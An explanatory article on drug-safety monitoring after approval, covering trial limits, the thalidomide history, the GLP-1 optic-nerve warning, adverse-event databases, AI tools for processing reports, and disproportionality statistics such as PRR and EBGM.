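# Drug-safety signals and the delay before withdrawal, with lessons for monitoring AI models

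## Why drugs are monitored after approval and how a withdrawal comes about

Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of harm from medicines, and most of it happens after a medicine goes on sale. Regulators approve a new drug based on trials in a few hundred or a few thousand people. Doctors may then prescribe it to millions, and some harms are discovered only then. If the evidence of harm looks strong enough, the regulator or the manufacturer adds a warning, limits the drug's use or takes it off the market.

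In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines and can require changes to their labels afterwards. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates medicines for the European Union, and the European Commission makes the final legal decision. National authorities send their reports of suspected drug reactions to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which keeps the World Health Organization's global database of these reports.

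### What approval trials miss

A drug's trial programme is a compromise, according to *Practical Aspects of Signal Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (2010), a report by a working group of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS). Patients want effective treatments soon, companies want some years of patent protection left when sales begin, and everyone would like to know more about safety first. Trial designers choose a trial's size mainly to show that the drug works, and they learn about its more common side effects along the way.

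In *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public assessment reports of 498 medicines that the EU approved between 2011 and 2023. The median number of people studied before approval was 1,787 for ordinary medicines, 333 for "orphan" medicines, which treat rare diseases, and 9,772 for vaccines. Across all medicines, the yearly median fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to mostly below 900 from 2017 on, as more drugs for rare diseases and narrow patient groups were approved. The median for ordinary medicines was close to the 1,708 that Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues (2013) found for 2000 to 2010 in *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*.

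Trials are also short. For drugs meant for long-term use against conditions that are not life-threatening, a 1994 international guideline recommends testing in at least 1,000 people in total, with 300 of them treated for six months and 100 for a year. Its drafters gave no reason for those figures. Bouwman and colleagues report that the share of ordinary long-term medicines falling short of the six-month standard rose from 20% to 46% between the two periods, but most of that rise seems to come from how missing figures were counted. The public documents had no usable six-month figure for 57 of their 154 medicines, and they counted those as failures, whereas Duijnhoven and colleagues had given missing figures the benefit of the doubt. Counted the earlier way, about 19% fall short. The standard itself is weak, because treating 100 people for a year will hardly ever reveal a cancer that takes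 three years to appear.

Picato, a gel for patches of sun-damaged skin (actinic keratosis), had this problem. Its developers tested it on 1,165 people, none of whom used it for more than three days. The EU approved it in 2012. A later study followed patients for three years to compare it with another treatment, imiquimod. By then, 15 of 240 Picato patients had skin cancer in the treated area, against 5 of 244 on imiquimod, according to SPS's *European Medicines Agency (EMA) review finds risks of Ingenol mebutate (Picato)*.

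Approval trials also tend to leave out elderly people, children, women of reproductive age and people with other illnesses, according to *Assessing short-term risk of ischemic stroke in relation to all prescribed medications*, which cites the painkiller rofecoxib as an example of what trials can miss. The drug's cardiovascular risk emerged only in larger trials after approval. People outside trials take more medicines at once, use drugs for untested purposes, and go without the scheduled visits and blood tests that might catch problems early.

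### The rule of three

If none of the n patients in a trial suffers a particular harm, the true risk may still be above zero, but with 95% confidence it is no more than about 3/n. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, took this "rule of three" from the Canadian statistician Hanley and urged surgeons to use it, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or complications from their series of keyhole operations.

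The derivation takes a few lines. If each patient runs a risk p, one patient escapes harm with probability 1 − p, and all n escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely it becomes that everyone escapes. The ceiling is the value of p at which that probability has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The approximation is good when there are more than about 30 patients.

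For 3,000 patients the ceiling is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. A drug that harms 1 user in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of causing no cases in a 3,000-patient programme. If two million people then take it, about 2,000 of them will be harmed. The chance of seeing no case rises to about 17% with the median of 1,787 patients that Bouwman and colleagues found, and to about 72% with the 333 patients of a typical orphan medicine.

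Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that one case would be enough for somebody to notice. That may be true of a strange and sudden illness, but a few heart attacks will occur among 3,000 middle-aged people whatever they take. To detect a common harm, researchers need to show an excess over a comparison group, which takes far more people. Duijnhoven and colleagues calculated how many people each arm of a study needs for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the harm occurs in about 1 person in 1,000 and the drug doubles the risk, each arm needs roughly 23,500 people. If the harm occurs in 1 in 5,000, each arm needs almost 118,000. A tenfold increase in risk is much easier to detect, requiring about 1,060 people per arm when the harm occurs in 1 in 1,000.

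### Events, signals and relative risk

In November 2026 the FDA ordered a new warning on all GLP-1 drugs, the class of diabetes and weight-loss medicines that includes Ozempic and Wegovy. The warning concerns NAION (non-arteritic anterior ischemic optic neuropathy), in which poor blood flow damages the optic nerve and can permanently impair sight in one eye.

An adverse event is anything harmful that happens to someone after they take a drug, whatever the cause. If a woman on Ozempic wakes up with blurred vision in one eye, that is an adverse event. It becomes a suspected adverse reaction when she or her doctor thinks the drug may have caused it.

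A signal is evidence of a possible new or changed link between a drug and an event, enough to justify investigating the link but not enough to prove it. For the FDA, the signal here was a study published in *JAMA Ophthalmology* in July 2024. Researchers looked at patients seen by eye-nerve specialists at one academic centre. Among those with type 2 diabetes, NAION was about four times as common in people taking semaglutide, the active ingredient of Ozempic and Wegovy.

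The background rate is how often the event occurs in similar people who do not take the drug. Published estimates for NAION run from 2.3 to 10.2 cases a year per 100,000 adults over 50, according to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Requires Class-Wide GLP-1 RA Labeling Changes for Potential NAION Risk* (2026). The people compared need to be similar because some have a higher risk to begin with, and diabetes is itself a risk factor for NAION. When the FDA searched health records of adults with type 2 diabetes, it found 30 to 32 cases per 100,000 person-years (one person-year is one person followed for one year) among those starting a GLP-1 drug, and rates of 26 and 31 among those starting two other kinds of drug. The GLP-1 rate is at least about three times that of the general population, but most of the apparent excess comes from the patients and their illness.

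Relative risk is the risk among people taking the drug divided by the risk in a comparison group. In the Picato study, 6.3% of patients on Picato developed skin cancer, compared with 2% on the other treatment, so the relative risk was about 3.

A confidence interval, usually at the 95% level, is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. A relative risk of 1 means no difference, so readers first check whether the interval includes 1. For Picato, the standard formula gives an interval of about 1.1 to 8.3, so the increase in risk is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The FDA's records study compared the risk of NAION on GLP-1 drugs with the risk on two other classes of diabetes drug. It used hazard ratios, a kind of relative risk that allows for the length of follow-up. The ratio was 1.43 (interval 1.02 to 2.01) compared with DPP-4 inhibitors and 1.19 (0.91 to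 1.54) compared with SGLT-2 inhibitors. The second result is compatible with no effect, so whether the study found a statistically significant increase depended on the comparison drug.

Randomised trials avoid that difficulty but have too few cases. The FDA pooled 126 of them, with 134,253 patients, and found 15 probable cases of NAION. The rates were 6.4 per 100,000 person-years on GLP-1 drugs and 3.8 in the comparison groups, a ratio of 1.7. A rough calculation from the case counts gives an interval of 0.6 to 4.9 for that ratio, so even the pooled trials could not show whether the drugs cause a harm this rare.

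### From launch to action

A drug usually goes from launch to a first report, then to a signal, an assessment and an action. Different people handle each step.

The first report normally comes from a doctor, pharmacist or patient, who writes to the manufacturer or the regulator. Manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. In the EU, they also prepare a risk management plan for each new drug, which sets out what they know about its risks, what they don't know and how they plan to find out. The regulator must approve the plan and can demand further studies. In the US, reports about drugs now go into the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which the FDA launched in March 2026 to replace several older databases, according to RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs.

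Reports become a signal when someone judges that they deserve investigation. The Danish Medicines Agency received the first Danish reports of NAION in patients taking semaglutide in the summer of 2024, according to its *PRAC assesses that NAION could be a very rare side effect*. The agency pressed for a European review after researchers published two studies of Danish health registers.

Assessment means testing the suspicion on data other than the reports that raised it, such as trials, health records, background rates and laboratory work on possible mechanisms. CIOMS classes signals as verified, refuted or indeterminate. Expert advisers do much of this work. The FDA can put questions to advisory committees of outside specialists, whose votes do not bind it. The EMA has a standing safety committee, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), which took up the Danish request in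 January 2025. At that point, two recent observational studies suggested a raised risk and two suggested none, according to the EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) 13-16 January 2025* (2025). In June 2025 the committee concluded that NAION is a very rare side effect of semaglutide. It may affect up to 1 in 10,000 users, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Eye disorder is a ‘very rare’ side effect of weight-loss drugs*.

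Other regulators acted later, and their warnings differed from the European one. Australia's regulator put a warning on every GLP-1 drug in July 2026, according to Attwooll's *TGA issues GLP-1 RA class-wide safety update* (2026). The FDA followed in November, 17 months after the European committee. It also covered the whole class but described the risk only as "potential". Novo Nordisk, which makes Ozempic and Wegovy, told reporters that the data do not establish cause and effect, according to ABC News' *FDA orders new warning on GLP-1 drugs over rare eye condition* (2026). The company's position is arguable given confidence intervals like those above, but a regulator does not have to wait for certainty before it warns people.

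An investigation can also clear a drug. In July 2023, the FDA began investigating reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in people taking GLP-1 drugs. An initial review of the trials found no link, but there were too few cases to be confident. The agency then pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients and separately compared self-harm among 2.2 million people who had started either a GLP-1 drug or an SGLT-2 inhibitor. Neither analysis found an increase. In January 2026, two and a half years after the inquiry began, the FDA (2026) asked manufacturers to delete the suicide warning from three weight-loss brands. The warning predated the reports and had been on the labels since approval because of experience with earlier weight-loss medicines.

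Courts mostly get involved afterwards, when patients who believe a drug injured them sue its maker, or when a company contests a regulator's order. The reports can be used as evidence in these cases. The law firm Reed Smith pointed out to drug companies' lawyers that the FDA's new database is also a convenient tool for plaintiffs' experts.

### Warnings, restrictions, suspensions and withdrawals

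The mildest formal action is to warn prescribers and patients of a risk on the drug's label, without restricting who can get the drug. The NAION warning is an example. A regulator can go a little further by adding a contraindication, a statement that certain patients should not take the drug, or by having a letter sent directly to doctors.

A restriction keeps the drug on sale but limits who may take it, for how long or under what supervision. For instance, the EMA's safety committee recommended that women use high-strength estradiol creams for no more than four weeks, according to Citeline's *EMA Suspends Leo’s Actinic Keratosis Drug Picato*. In the United States, the FDA can attach conditions through a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a programme the manufacturer must run.

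Suspension removes a drug from sale temporarily, usually while an assessment continues. Withdrawal is permanent, and either the regulator or the company can initiate it. Early in 2020, the EMA suspended Picato, a gel, while its committee studied the skin cancer data. Weeks later, on 11 February, the authorisation ended at the company's request. The EMA still completed its review, concluding on 30 April that the gel's risks outweighed its benefits.

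Safety withdrawals are hard to count because companies can give commercial reasons for withdrawing a drug. Of the 498 medicines in the study by Bouwman and colleagues, 42 had lost their authorisation by October 2025. The withdrawal letters gave commercial reasons for 41 of them, so only Picato is on record as a safety withdrawal. The researchers take this as a sign that the EU's risk management plans have been adequate. This is weak evidence, because a company whose drug sells poorly and may also be unsafe can truthfully give poor sales as the reason.

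A withdrawal also applies only in the country that orders it. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers products withdrawn between 1953 and 2013. Only 43 of the 462 were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in a single country. The median time from the first reported reaction to the first withdrawal in any country was six years.

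## Thalidomide and the collection of reports from doctors and patients

In the 1950s, a doctor who suspected that a medicine was harming patients could write to the manufacturer, speak at a conference or send a letter to a journal. Doctors tried all three with thalidomide, a sedative that the German company Chemie Grünenthal launched in November 1957 as Contergan. The drug also relieved morning sickness, so many women took it in early pregnancy. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) reports that companies sold it in 46 countries and that it caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 children. Up to 40% of the babies with severe damage died in infancy, and nobody knows how many miscarriages and stillbirths the drug caused. Several governments responded by setting up schemes to collect doctors' reports of suspected harm in one place, and today's databases grew out of them.

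### The first warnings, about nerve damage

Grünenthal marketed thalidomide as non-toxic, largely because mice in its researchers' tests had survived more than 5,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Phenobarbitone, a common sedative, killed half the mice at 300 milligrams per kilogram. *The History of Thalidomide* attributes the mice's survival to poor absorption. Thalidomide barely dissolves in water, and the researchers never measured how much of it reached the blood. George Somers, chief pharmacologist at the British distributor Distillers, later found that a finely ground version in sugar solution, much like a syrup Grünenthal was selling for children, was highly toxic to mice. Nobody gave thalidomide to pregnant animals before it went on sale.

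In October 1959 a neurologist named Voss told Grünenthal about three patients who had developed peripheral neuritis, a form of nerve damage, after a year on Contergan. The company replied that "no such side effects have come to our notice", although doctors and pharmacists had been telling its representatives about tingling and cold hands and feet since April. Voss described the cases at a congress in April 1960, and other doctors then came forward. One of them, Frenkel, wrote a paper on 20 patients. Grünenthal's representatives tried to get Frenkel to withdraw or delay it. Frenkel refused, but for unclear reasons the paper did not appear until May 1961. By then a Scottish doctor, Leslie Florence, had published a letter about four patients in the *British Medical Journal* of 31 December 1960.

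By the end of May 1961, 19 months after Voss's warning, there were at least 1,300 known cases of nerve damage, and Grünenthal took steps to make thalidomide available only on prescription. Diabetes, alcohol and vitamin deficiency can cause the same kind of nerve damage, so a doctor who saw only one case had little reason to blame a sleeping pill.

### How doctors recognised the malformations

The typical malformation was phocomelia, in which the long bones of the arms or legs are short or missing and the hands or feet grow close to the trunk. Hardly any doctor had seen it before. When Weidenbach, a Munich gynaecologist, described a case in 1959, there was no similar one in the German literature or in the records that a Bavarian institution for disabled children had kept since 1913.

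When an event is as rare as phocomelia, a few cases are enough to suggest that something has changed. The obstetrician William McBride delivered a baby with phocomelia at the Women's Hospital in Sydney on 4 May 1961. He had seven years' experience and had never seen a case there. Two more babies with similar limbs were born at the hospital by 8 June.

A rough calculation shows how strong this evidence was. The hospital had about 4,000 births a year. If it had no cases in the previous seven years, or 28,000 births, the background rate was at most about 1 in 9,000 by the rule of three. About 380 babies were born there in the five weeks after the first case, so the chance of two more cases by coincidence was at most about 1 in 1,200. This calculation slightly overstates the evidence, because the cases determine where the five weeks begin and end.

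McBride went through the mothers' notes and found that all three had taken thalidomide and no other drug. On 13 June, at McBride's request, the hospital stopped using it. McBride twice asked a professor of pharmacology to test the drug on animals, but the professor thought the evidence too circumstantial to justify the expense.

German doctors saw many more cases but took longer to find the cause. At a meeting in September 1960, Kosenow and Pfeiffer presented two children born on consecutive days in the same small town. Wiedemann, a paediatrician, saw four children with limb defects at a clinic in Krefeld between 1950 and 1959, then 13 in ten months of 1960 and 1961. He ruled out infection, radiation and attempted abortion, and suspected a newly introduced poison.

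Thalidomide was hard to identify as the cause of the birth defects because it did the mother little obvious harm. It damaged the embryo only between about 20 and 36 days after conception, and nobody saw the damage until the birth, more than seven months later. By then parents had often forgotten about a sleeping pill. When Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, asked one family about medicines, they listed ten but left out Contergan, the German brand of thalidomide. Other mothers had unknowingly taken thalidomide in mixtures whose labels did not name it.

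False information also caused delay. In August 1961 the paediatrician Weicker collected 20 case histories and found Contergan, the German brand of thalidomide, in five of them. Weicker dropped the idea that the drug was responsible after being told that it was widely used in the United States, which had no such epidemic. In fact, the drug was never on sale there. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed it for the FDA, later recalled that a letter from the German company gave the same false impression.

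The earlier reports of nerve damage helped to identify the cause of the birth defects. According to Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide*, a father suggested Contergan to Lenz as the cause because he had read that the tablets could damage nerves. Lenz told Weicker, who rechecked a collection of case histories that had grown since August and found 34 mothers who had definitely taken the drug.

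On 16 November 1961 Lenz sent Grünenthal a letter setting out the evidence, and the company withdrew the drug before the end of the month. Distillers' London office received McBride's warning on 21 November, more than five months after the Sydney hospital had acted, and Distillers withdrew the drug in Britain. The drug remained licensed in Canada until March 1962, according to *The revival of thalidomide* (2011).

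Some experts still doubted the link. In April 1962 Josef Warkany, a leading authority on birth defects, pointed out that some mothers who took thalidomide had healthy babies, and that some mothers of affected babies denied taking it. The drug was dangerous only during a short period of pregnancy, which explained the healthy babies, and some mothers had taken it unknowingly in unlabelled mixtures, which explained at least some of the denials. *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie* (Lenz and Knapp, 1962) reported that the malformations affected 0.17% of newborns in Hamburg, or about 1 in 590, while other malformations had not increased. That made it unlikely that doctors were simply recording birth defects more carefully. Also in April 1962, Somers published a letter showing that the drug deformed the limbs of unborn rabbits. The end of the epidemic after the withdrawal finally convinced Warkany, but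 nobody could have had that evidence beforehand.

### Frances Kelsey and the American application

The FDA never formally rejected thalidomide. In September 1960 it assigned the American company Merrell's application to Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. Kelsey's supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be an easy start, according to Kelsey's later oral history for the FDA. At the time, a drug was approved automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey considered most of the clinical reports testimonials, not scientific studies, and a colleague questioned how well the drug was absorbed. On 10 November, just as the 60 days ran out, Kelsey asked Merrell for more information, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*. The company sent more material several times, and each time the reviewers found it insufficient.

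Early in 1961 Kelsey read Florence's letter in the *British Medical Journal*. Kelsey reasoned that a drug that could damage an adult's nerves after some months might also harm a fetus exposed for as long, and asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. Merrell had almost none and offered to put a warning on the label. Around September 1961, when German doctors were seeing affected babies every week, Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, argued that any problem would already have come to light because so many people had used the drug. This would be true only if someone was looking for the problem and could connect it to the drug.

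The news from Germany surprised Kelsey, who had objected only because there was no evidence that the drug was safe. Merrell formally withdrew its application in March 1962.

By then, Merrell had given samples to more than 1,000 American doctors, many of whom understood that approval was close and that they didn't need to keep careful records. The FDA knew of only 30 or 40 of these doctors. Merrell sent its first warning letter to that smaller group in December 1961, and the others did not hear until early 1962. The FDA obtained the full list in April and sent inspectors to collect the remaining samples. It learned of about 17 affected children born in the United States. In roughly half of the cases, the mother had obtained the drug abroad.

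### From yellow cards to global databases

Britain set up a Committee on the Safety of Drugs, which in 1964 sent doctors prepaid yellow cards for reporting suspected reactions. This Yellow Card scheme has accepted reports from patients across the country since 2005. In 1968 the World Health Organization began a pilot programme to pool reports from ten countries. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre has run the programme's database, now called VigiBase, since 1978.

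These schemes solved one of the problems of 1961: doctors in different towns each had a few cases and did not know about the others. They could not have solved every problem, because a doctor can only name a drug on a card after finding out that the patient took it. Weicker at first found Contergan in just a quarter of the histories.

In the United States, Congress tightened the drug laws in 1962, and companies had to start reporting adverse reactions to the FDA. The agency's computer database, AERS, was fully running by 1998 and had received about 2.3 million reports by 2002, according to IntuitionLabs' *The FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Explained*. Its successor, FAERS, opened in September 2012. In March 2026 the FDA moved those reports into the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which also covers vaccines, cosmetics and animal medicines and was due to add medical devices,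 food and tobacco by the end of May. The seven older databases cost about $37 million a year to run, according to the FDA. The agency now publishes new drug reports in close to real time instead of every quarter.

### What happens to a report

Suppose a woman taking Ozempic loses part of the sight in one eye, and her doctor suspects NAION, the optic nerve damage described earlier. A valid report needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. Initials or an age are enough to identify the patient. The European Medicines Agency's *Reporting suspected side effects* (2026) says people should report even when it is unclear whether the medicine was responsible, or when the leaflet already lists the side effect.

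American doctors and patients report voluntarily, but manufacturers have deadlines. If a reaction is serious and the label does not mention it, the company must send the report to the FDA within 15 calendar days of having the four elements. Serious reactions include death, danger to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability, birth defects and other events of similar medical importance. Once the warning that the FDA ordered in November 2026 is on the label, the company can include an ordinary case of NAION in a periodic report instead of a 15-day report. In the EU, companies have 15 days to report any serious reaction, whether or not the label lists it, and 90 days to report any other reaction.

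Someone then has to translate the doctor's words into terms from MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities. Its tens of thousands of entries are grouped, through several levels, into 27 broad classes such as eye disorders. If the doctor wrote "NAION", the coder will choose "optic ischaemic neuropathy". If the patient reported the problem herself before seeing a specialist, the entry may be "vision blurred", and anyone who later searches only for the diagnosis will miss her report. A standard electronic format lets companies and regulators in different countries exchange the reports.

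The patient, the doctor and the company may all report the same case, so safety reviewers have to look for duplicates by comparing details such as age, dates and the description of the illness. If they miss a duplicate, they count the same patient twice.

An American case goes into AEMS. Because the case is serious and Ozempic is also sold in Europe, the company must also send it to EudraVigilance, the EU's database. VigiBase may receive it too. Adding the three databases' totals would therefore count many patients more than once.

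*Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (Lakhan, 2026) found that AEMS held 32,815,201 reports on drugs and biological medicines on the day it opened. About 32% came from outside the United States. Patients and other non-professionals sent 48%, and 49% were listed under health professionals, a category that in AEMS also includes manufacturers' reports. The yearly number rose from 1.2 million in 2014 to about 2.4 million in 2022 and has stayed above two million since. The FDA receives about 6 million reports a year on everything it regulates, including vaccines, devices and food. EudraVigilance receives well over a million a year, and VigiBase had more than 35 million in total by 2024.

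### What the reports leave out

Most adverse drug reactions never reach a database. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of reactions reported with the number that occurred. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. For serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%. These studies are old, and patients now report far more, so the figures may be different today.

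The range of under-reporting rates is too wide to estimate the true number of cases by multiplying the number of reports. If 94% of cases go unreported, each report represents about 17 cases. At 82% it represents between five and six, and at 98% it represents 50. Missing reports matter least for something like phocomelia. If doctors had seen 100 affected babies and reported six of them, six reports would have been plenty to signal a problem. Missing reports matter much more for a heart attack in a 65-year-old, because the doctor will probably never think of the drug.

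Publicity changes who reports and what they blame. Lakhan mentions media attention, regulatory warnings and lawsuits as causes of such changes. The heartburn drug Zantac (ranitidine) appears in 356,186 reports, more than the diabetes drug metformin, which is far more widely used. In April 2020 the FDA asked companies to withdraw ranitidine because it could contain a probable carcinogen, and tens of thousands of people sued. Many of the reports probably come from that period and concern cancers that patients had developed years before. But publicity also prompts true reports, as it did when the father who had read about nerve damage spoke to Lenz. A surge of reports after a news story looks the same in either case.

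Many reports in AEMS also lack basic facts, with the patient's age missing from 38.5% and the sex from 12.4%. Without an age, a reviewer can hardly judge whether a stroke was unusual. The FDA tells users of the database that nobody medically confirms the information before it goes in. The illness being treated, rather than the drug, may have caused the event.

Above all, the databases do not record how many people took each drug. Humira, an arthritis drug, has the most reports, with 662,612, but it has been on sale since 2002 and a great many people have used it. Aspirin is third, with 492,061, but the count includes every drug named in a report, and aspirin is often named only because the patient was also taking it. Without the number of users, nobody can calculate a drug's risk from the reports alone, or say that one drug is safer than another because it has fewer reports. Statistical screening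 partly gets around this by comparing drugs' shares of reports.

AEMS makes such comparisons much easier to attempt. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, advised companies to expect more questions from consumers and campaigners, some based on misreadings. There may also be a feedback effect if a chart from the database leads to a news story that prompts more reports.

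### AI in the processing of reports

Regulators receive more than two million drug reports a year, so they have good reason to automate the work. AEMS uses AI to turn reports into digital records and to remove personal details before publication, according to the FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*. AI also helps new reports to appear faster. In June 2025 the agency gave its staff a language model called Elsa, whose uses include summarising adverse events.

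The FDA's descriptions of AEMS give no error rates for these tools. If software misreads a handwritten drug name or drops the date the patient stopped taking the drug, the mistake could be hard for a reviewer to spot because the record looks clean. Morgan Lewis noted that the FDA's new ways of turning reports into database entries may affect what the database contains.

*Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024), a paper by FDA staff, describes about a decade of earlier attempts to help the agency's safety reviewers with software. The reviewers accepted a program for finding duplicate reports but not one for judging whether a drug caused the reported event. The duplicate finder extracts clinical details from the written account of each case and compares them, much as the reviewers did by hand. Its errors do limited harm, and reviewers can check a suggested pair quickly because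 the program shows which details matched.

To judge whether a medicine caused a reported event, a reviewer has to weigh the timing, the patient's other illnesses and medicines, and other possible explanations. Developers trained software on reports that experts had rated on a five-point scale. The software could help pick out the reports most worth reading, but it was not accurate enough to use unless an expert checked its predictions. Reviewers also objected that it did not explain its ratings and could not consider what they knew from outside the report.

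Most of that software was much simpler than current language models, which understand a doctor's narrative far better, so its results are little guide to what is possible now. But experts also disagree about cause, and a better model does not change that. When Ball and colleagues reduced the five ratings to two, separating "possible" or stronger from "unlikely" or "unassessable", all three experts gave the same answer for only 61% of the reports, compared with the 25% expected if each had tossed a coin. Developers can test a duplicate finder against known duplicates, but when a model judges cause, they often have no agreed answer to check it against.

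## Finding signals in reports by statistics

The databases do not show how many people took each drug, so analysts compare the share of each drug's reports that mention a particular reaction. If 2% of the reports on one drug mention hepatitis, compared with 0.5% of the reports on all other drugs, the drug may be damaging people's livers. Regulators and drug companies routinely screen their databases for this kind of excess, called disproportionality, to decide which reports their staff should read closely.

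The idea predates the computers that made it practical. In 1968 Napke, who worked on Canada's reporting scheme, designed a cabinet with a pigeonhole for each combination of drug and event. Coloured tabs marked the severe or unusual reports, so staff could see where they were accumulating. In 1974, according to CIOMS, the statistician Finney proposed comparing shares. But the method became routine only after Evans rediscovered it in 1998 and the British authorities began using it on their database.

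### One table and four measures

Suppose a database holds 200,000 reports, of which 1,000 concern drug X. An analyst who wants to know about hepatitis sorts all the reports into four cells:

| | Hepatitis | Other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 198,000 | 199,000 |
| Total | 1,020 | 198,980 | 200,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the share of drug X's reports that mention hepatitis, divided by the same share for all other drugs:

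PRR = [a/(a + b)] ÷ [c/(c + d)] = 0.02 ÷ 0.005025 = 3.98

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares. Drug X has 20 hepatitis reports to 980 others, and the other drugs have 1,000 to 198,000:

ROR = (a/b) ÷ (c/d) = ad/bc = 4.04

The PRR and ROR are nearly equal here because few reports in either row mention hepatitis, so b is almost the same as a + b.

The information component (IC), which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre introduced in 1998, starts from an expected number of reports. If drug X had nothing to do with hepatitis, hepatitis should make up the same share of its reports as of the whole database, which is 1,020 in 200,000. Out of 1,000 reports, that is 5.1:

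Expected reports = (a + b)(a + c)/(a + b + c + d) = 5.1

The 20 reports are 3.92 times the expected number. This ratio is slightly lower than the PRR because drug X's own 20 reports count towards the expected number. The IC is the base-2 logarithm of observed over expected, so 0 means no excess, 1 means twice the expected number of reports and 2 means four times. In practice, analysts add 0.5 to both the observed and expected numbers before taking the logarithm, for reasons explained below, which gives log₂(20.5/5.6), or about 1.87.

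All of these figures are uncertain, because the 20 reports could easily have been 15 or 25. The 95% confidence interval for the PRR comes from this formula:

exp[ln PRR ± 1.96 × √(1/a − 1/(a + b) + 1/c − 1/(c + d))]

For drug X the interval runs from 2.57 to 6.17. Almost all of its width comes from the term 1/a, and the other 199,980 reports add little to it. A bigger database therefore makes the estimate much more precise only if it includes more reports of this drug with this event.

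### Shrinkage

When there are very few reports, the ratio of reported to expected cases can be very large by chance. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) gives the example of one report of a drug and an event where the expected number is 0.01. The raw ratio is 100, and a single wrong diagnosis could have produced it.

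Adding 0.5 to both numbers lowers the ratio to 1.5/0.51, or 2.94, which is an IC of about 1.56. For drug X and hepatitis, the same step only lowers the ratio from 3.92 to 3.66. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls the ratio towards 1 (no excess). The effect is strongest when there is little evidence.

The 0.5 comes from Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst starts with an assumption and revises it as data come in. Here the analyst first assumes that the true ratio follows a gamma distribution, a curve over the positive numbers, with a mean of 1. If the observed count is n and the expected count is E, the revised distribution has a mean of (n + 0.5)/(E + 0.5). It also gives a 95% range of plausible values, whose lower end is an IC of about −2.2 for the single report and about 1.2 for drug X and hepatitis. With this version of the formula, it takes at least three reports to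 bring the lower end above zero, however small the expected count, and three are enough if the expected count is below about 0.35.

In the Uppsala centre's data, for example, the first report of back pain with the painkiller suprofen arrived in late 1983, when the drug had only 46 reports in all. The IC became positive, but its range was very wide. The third report arrived by the end of 1985 and raised the lower end of the range above zero.

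The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM), which the FDA uses, estimates the starting assumption from the database itself. DuMouchel introduced the approach in *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999) for tables with millions of cells, most of which contain 0 or 1. It works as follows:

1. A program calculates the observed count n and the expected count E for every pair of drug and event.
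2. It assumes that the true ratios come from a mixture of two gamma distributions, which allows most pairs to have ratios near 1 and a few to have much higher ones. It finds the five numbers that describe this mixture (two for each distribution, and a weight) by looking for the values that best fit all the counts.
3. For each pair, it combines the mixture with that pair's own n and E. If a distribution has parameters α and β, its revised mean is (α + n)/(β + E), the same form as above.
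4. The EBGM is the geometric mean of the resulting mixture, that is, the exponential of the average logarithm of the ratio.

*Advances in Ontology-Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Dame, Belloni and colleagues, 2025) lists the values from which programs usually begin the search in step 2: α = 0.2 and β = 0.1 for one distribution, α = 2 and β = 4 for the other, and a weight of one third on the first. A real database would lead to different values, but these are enough to show the arithmetic. They give an EBGM of about 3.8 for drug X and hepatitis, and about 2.9 for the single report with a raw ratio of 100. Shrinkage can be much stronger in practice. In an FDA plot of the agency's own data, single reports with a raw ratio of 10,000 had an EBGM close to 1.

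Analysts compare each measure with a threshold. The usual ones below are from *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*:

| Measure | Drug X and hepatitis | Usual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | 3.98 (95% interval 2.57 to 6.17), chi-square 41 | PRR of at least 2, chi-square of at least 4 and at least 3 reports; or lower limit above 1 and at least 3 reports |
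| ROR | 4.04 (95% interval 2.58 to 6.32) | Lower limit above 1 and at least 3 reports |
| IC | 1.87 (lower limit about 1.2) | Lower limit above 0 |
| EBGM | About 3.8 (lower limit of 90% interval about 2.5) | Lower limit of at least 2 |

Chi-square measures how far the counts in the four cells differ from what chance would produce, and chance alone would give a value of 4 or more about 1 time in 20. Drug X passes every test. A pair that passes is a "signal of disproportionate reporting", which is only a statistical result. It becomes a signal in the full sense after someone reads the reports and finds the suspicion plausible.

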